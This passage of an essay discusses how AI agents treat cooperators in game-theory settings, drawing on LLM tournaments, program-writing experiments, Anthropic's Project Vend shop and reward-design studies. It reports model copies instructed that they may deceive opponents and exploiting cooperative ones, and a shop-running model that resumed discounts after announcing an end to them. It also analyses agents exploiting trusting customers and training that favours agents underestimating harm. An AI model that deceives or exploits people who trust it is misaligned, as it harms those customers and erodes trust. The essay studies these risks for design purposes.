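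One of the classic strategies, a Bayesian program, was close to a prudent rule. It estimates how likely its opponent is to be playing tit for tat, grim trigger, unconditional cooperation or unconditional defection, and makes the best reply to the most likely one. In the first tournament with the newer models, it grew from 2 players to 7 out of 24. But in the tournament with mostly language models, it cooperated again after mutual cooperation more than 99% of the time, so it seldom probed for players it could exploit.

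### Models that read and write programs

Language models can also play source-code games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could tell from a program's code how it would treat an unconditional cooperator. They asked the models whether each of 239 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library would cooperate with such a player in all ten rounds.

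OpenAI's o4-mini classified 88% of the programs correctly after the researchers removed the comments and the names of the strategies. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it got 84% right. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 reached 88% and 85% without the strategies' names when they reasoned step by step. Mistral Small, a weaker model, was right only 40% of the time on the original code when it had to answer at once, and 80% when it could reason first. All the models were less accurate at classifying programs that make random moves.

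A judge, who cooperates only with players who would spare an unconditional cooperator, needs this ability. Suppose judges misread 12% of the players they meet, and are equally likely to misread exploiters and everyone else. If a player defects whenever a judge defects against it, then with Philipps's scores a player who spares unconditional cooperators averages 1.88 against a judge instead of 2, and an exploiter averages 1.12 instead of 1. It then takes about four judges for every three unconditional cooperators to cancel the gain from exploitation, instead of three.

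In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that played ten rounds against each other. Each copy then saw its opponent's program and the results, and wrote a new program. This happened ten times in each run. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their score, and others to do so as cooperatively as possible. They told a third group that they could deceive their opponents, including through how they wrote their code.

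All three groups scored best against the cooperative copies, so there was some exploitation, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe as moderate. The cooperative copies' instructions allowed them to defend their score, so they weren't unconditional cooperators. Many of their programs tried to counter the opponent's last program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which is fair to unconditional cooperators. Opponents could rewrite their programs after every match and stop cooperating with an exploiter, so even selfish players had reason to be fair.

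Cooperation fared worse in the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. Taking a coin of the other player's colour earns 1 point and takes 2 from the other player. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated how a mixed population would evolve, copies that simply maximised their score took over in this game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive copies. The researchers suggest that cooperators did better there because tit for tat is easy to write, while the Coin Game has no equally simple way to reciprocate.

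### A shop that gave too much away

An agent can also be too generous. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through the office's messaging system.

Customers talked the model into giving them discount codes, and it gave some goods away. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. It also stocked up on metal cubes and sold them at a loss. The value of the business fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too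 willing to do what customers asked.

For a second trial later that year, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper better records of its costs, and added another AI agent as its manager. The shop mostly stopped losing money. The manager helped less than Anthropic had hoped, since it approved most requests to be lenient with customers. Making the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped more.

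None of these changes required the shop to take advantage of anyone. The shop's losses are a good reason not to build an unconditional cooperator, but they don't help a designer choose between the fair rule and the prudent rule, because neither can be exploited.

### Rewards for not exploiting cooperators

A designer who wants an agent to be fair can reward fairness during training. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried several such rewards on simple learning programs. Each pair of programs played 10,000 rounds, choosing moves at random at first and then increasingly choosing those that had earned the highest reward. Their scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma were Philipps's with 1 added to each. The researchers repeated each pairing 100 times.

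A selfish learner received its own score as its reward. The learner that they call deontological, or duty-based, received the following reward instead:

- −5 if it defected and the other player had cooperated in the previous round
- 0 otherwise.

A third learner was rewarded for equality. If *x* and *y* were the two players' scores in a round, its reward was 1 − |*x* − *y*|/(*x* + *y*). It got 1 for making the same move as the other player and 0.4 for making the opposite move, so in a single round this reward favoured exactly the moves that the fair rule prescribes. A fourth, kind learner got 5 for cooperating, whatever the other player did.

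The table shows how each learner was playing at the end of training.

| Reward | Against an unconditional defector | Against a selfish learner | Against a learner with the same reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | Defected | Both defected | Both defected |
| Penalty for defecting against a cooperator | Defected in half the runs | Cooperated and got exploited | Both cooperated |
| Equality | Defected | Both defected | Both defected in half the runs |
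| Kindness | Cooperated and got exploited | Cooperated and got exploited | Both cooperated |

The selfish learner defected against both an unconditional cooperator and tit for tat in every run. Defecting against tit for tat earned it 2 points a round, when steady cooperation would have earned 3. A prudent player would have cooperated with tit for tat, so rewarding an agent for its own score doesn't guarantee that it will learn even the prudent rule.

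The penalty stopped the duty-based learner from ever exploiting another learner, but the learner couldn't reliably defend itself. Its own score doesn't count towards its reward, so against a defector it gets zero whichever move it makes and has no reason to prefer defecting.

The equality reward has a different weakness. Mutual defection is as equal as mutual cooperation, so two learners with this reward have no reason to prefer the better outcome. After 10,000 rounds, these learners were exploiting more cooperative ones in 15% to 20% of runs. The researchers found that this happened because the learners hadn't finished learning, and the exploitation disappeared after 50,000 rounds.

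Combining the first two rewards should solve the duty-based learner's problem. The agent would receive its own score minus a penalty *k* for defecting against someone who cooperated in the previous round. This reward implements the earlier idea of giving up *k* points to avoid exploiting a person. With Philipps's scores, any penalty above 1 makes the agent cooperate with an unconditional cooperator while still defecting against defectors. Tennant and colleagues mention mixing selfish and moral rewards as future work.

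Even this combined reward doesn't protect someone the agent meets only once, since there is no previous round. The designer would have to base the penalty on what the agent expects the other player to do now.

### Valuing others according to who they are

An agent could instead adjust its concern for other players as it learns about them. In 2025 Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, proposed a player called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It chooses the option with the highest value of

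own points + the sum of *B* × the other player's points, over all other players,

where *B* is its estimate of the probability that the other player makes decisions by this same formula. *B* does the work of the fixed weight *w* discussed earlier, but it changes with the evidence.

Suppose Rose is a Bayesian Reciprocator, and other people may be reciprocators like her, altruists who count everyone's points as much as their own, or selfish players. As in the paper, she starts by giving a stranger a 50% chance of being a reciprocator and a 25% chance of being each of the other two types. She also allows for a chance of about 1% that someone makes the wrong move by accident.

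1. Rose sees Bill give something to a stranger. A selfish person would do this only by mistake, but a reciprocator and an altruist would both do it. Her estimate that Bill is a reciprocator rises to about 66%.
2. She sees him do the same several more times. Her estimate stays at about two thirds, because reciprocators and altruists still behave alike.
3. She sees him give something to a man everyone knows to be selfish. A reciprocator would do this only by mistake. If this had been the first thing she saw, her estimate would have dropped from 50% to about 2.5%, and after the earlier gifts it drops to about the same level.
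4. She now counts each of Bill's points as worth about a fortieth of one of her own. In the game with the caps, keeping hers is worth 3 to her and giving it away is worth 2.05, so she keeps both.

The third step closely resembles PrudentBot's test, with a selfish player in place of DefectBot. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that reciprocators are slow to tell altruists from other reciprocators in private games, and quicker when they can watch the other player's games with selfish players. So although the formula includes concern for others, it leads to the prudent rule of defecting against unconditional cooperators. The paper calls its player a "parochial cooperator".

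In the paper's evolutionary simulations, these reciprocators became the most common type in a population that also contained altruists and selfish players, once each pair played at least three games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they outcompeted tit for tat, win-stay lose-shift and several other strategies under most of the conditions tested, and they kept cooperation going when mistakes were frequent.

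A designer could make the Bayesian Reciprocator fairer by letting *B* be the probability that the other player is either a reciprocator or an altruist. Rose would then become more concerned for Bill when she saw him helping a selfish man, and she would give him her cap. But altruists would become more common and selfish players could exploit them, which was Danielson's worry. Nobody knows how well the changed player would do in the same simulations.

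### What exploitation does to trust

These simulations measure how well a strategy does for itself. In 2022 the computer scientist Kuipers, in *Trust and Cooperation*, was more concerned with what a selfish agent does to the society around it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Cooperating usually makes people vulnerable to their partners, so they do it only if they trust them.
2. Every decision-maker has to simplify the world, and a simplified model may leave out something important.
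3. If an agent's measure of success leaves out trust and the welfare of society, the agent will deliberately exploit partners who have made themselves vulnerable.
4. People who have been exploited become less willing to trust, and not only towards the agent that exploited them.
5. When many agents behave this way, people cooperate less, and society has fewer resources for dealing with threats such as climate change.

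The first three steps are hard to dispute, since the third describes what the selfish learner did to every cooperative learner it met. The fourth and fifth depend on how people react, and Kuipers supports them with general evidence about trust rather than measurements of how people respond to artificial agents.

A selfish company will take some of this damage into account. Suppose its agent exploits a customer who would have dealt with the company *n* more times. With probability *f*, the customer finds out and stops cooperating. The company gains 1 point now but loses 1 point in each later dealing if he finds out, so on average it comes out ahead only if *nf* is less than 1. With ten later dealings, a chance of discovery above 10% would deter it.

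But if the customer also becomes suspicious of honest companies, those companies and their customers bear the loss, and the exploiting company has no selfish reason to care. It also has little to fear from a customer who never finds out, no matter how often they deal with each other later.

### A thermostat, another company's agent and a man who never checks

Suppose an agent schedules overnight work on a company's computers and shares a limited power supply with the heating in an empty building. The thermostat turns the heating down whenever power is short. The agent can use the power this frees, or hold back so that the building stays warmer. Kuipers wouldn't call the thermostat's behaviour cooperation, because he reserves the word for agents that choose actions to pursue their own goals. Nobody loses if the agent takes the power, so it should. An agent trained with the penalty would hold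 back needlessly, because the penalty depends only on the moves.

Suppose the agent is buying supplies from another company's agent. If the seller offers good terms only to buyers who deal fairly, all three designs can cooperate with it, although a Bayesian Reciprocator must first become confident enough that the seller is like itself. The case is harder if the seller gives a discount to anyone who asks, as Anthropic's shop did. The seller's owner loses money, but businesses expect each other to bargain. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that an agent negotiating a contract shouldn't split the difference if it can get a better deal. A penalty for accepting the discount would make the buying agent bad at its job, but it would be different if the agent invented a story to get the discount.

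Suppose an insurance broker uses an AI agent to recommend policies, and one customer is an elderly man who signs whatever the agent recommends. A suitable policy is worth 2 to him and 2 to the broker. An unsuitable policy with a high commission is worth nothing to him and 3 to the broker. Since he'll sign either one, a prudent agent recommends the unsuitable policy.

The customer is in a weaker position than the shopkeeper who let honest-looking customers pay later, since she caught some of the cheats. If he refused more than half of the bad policies, with each refusal leaving both sides with 1, the prudent agent would do better to recommend good ones. Under the prudent rule, the more completely a customer trusts the agent, the less reason it has to treat him well. Soares's argument about a powerful AI has the same structure, with humanity in the customer's place.

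| Design | Thermostat | A seller that rewards fair dealing | The man who never checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudent rule with own score only | Takes the power | Cooperates | Exploits him |
| Own score minus a penalty of 5 | Holds back for nobody's benefit | Cooperates | Recommends the good policy |
| Bayesian Reciprocator | Takes the power | Cooperates if the seller seems to be like itself | Exploits him once it has seen that he trusts everybody |

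The table assumes that the penalty covers cooperation the agent expects now, so the penalty protects the man the first time he buys a policy. The Bayesian Reciprocator might treat him well at first. But if it learns that he also signs whatever known cheats offer him, it will infer that he isn't a reciprocator and stop giving weight to his losses.

The broker could avoid the problem by rewarding the agent for how well its customers do. If it won't, the most promising design seems to be the penalty multiplied by the probability *q* that exploiting the other side would wrong somebody. With a penalty of 5, the agent cooperates with an unconditional cooperator when *q* is above 20%. *q* is close to zero for the thermostat and close to one for the elderly man. For the seller that gives everyone a discount, *q* depends on what companies in that trade may expect of each other, which the designer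 has to judge.

Such an agent would also need to recognise exploitation outside labelled games. In the experiments by Tennant and colleagues, one of the two moves was always defection, but an insurance agent's options aren't labelled that way. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by giving their players constantly changing games with unlabelled options, so the players had to judge each option by its effect on everyone's points. The insurance agent could do the same, and treat a recommendation as exploitation if it would leave a trusting customer worse off than if he had never asked.

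But the designer shouldn't let the agent learn *q* from its own rewards. An agent that underestimates *q* receives a smaller penalty each time it exploits someone, so training would favour agents that are too quick to conclude that they are wronging nobody.
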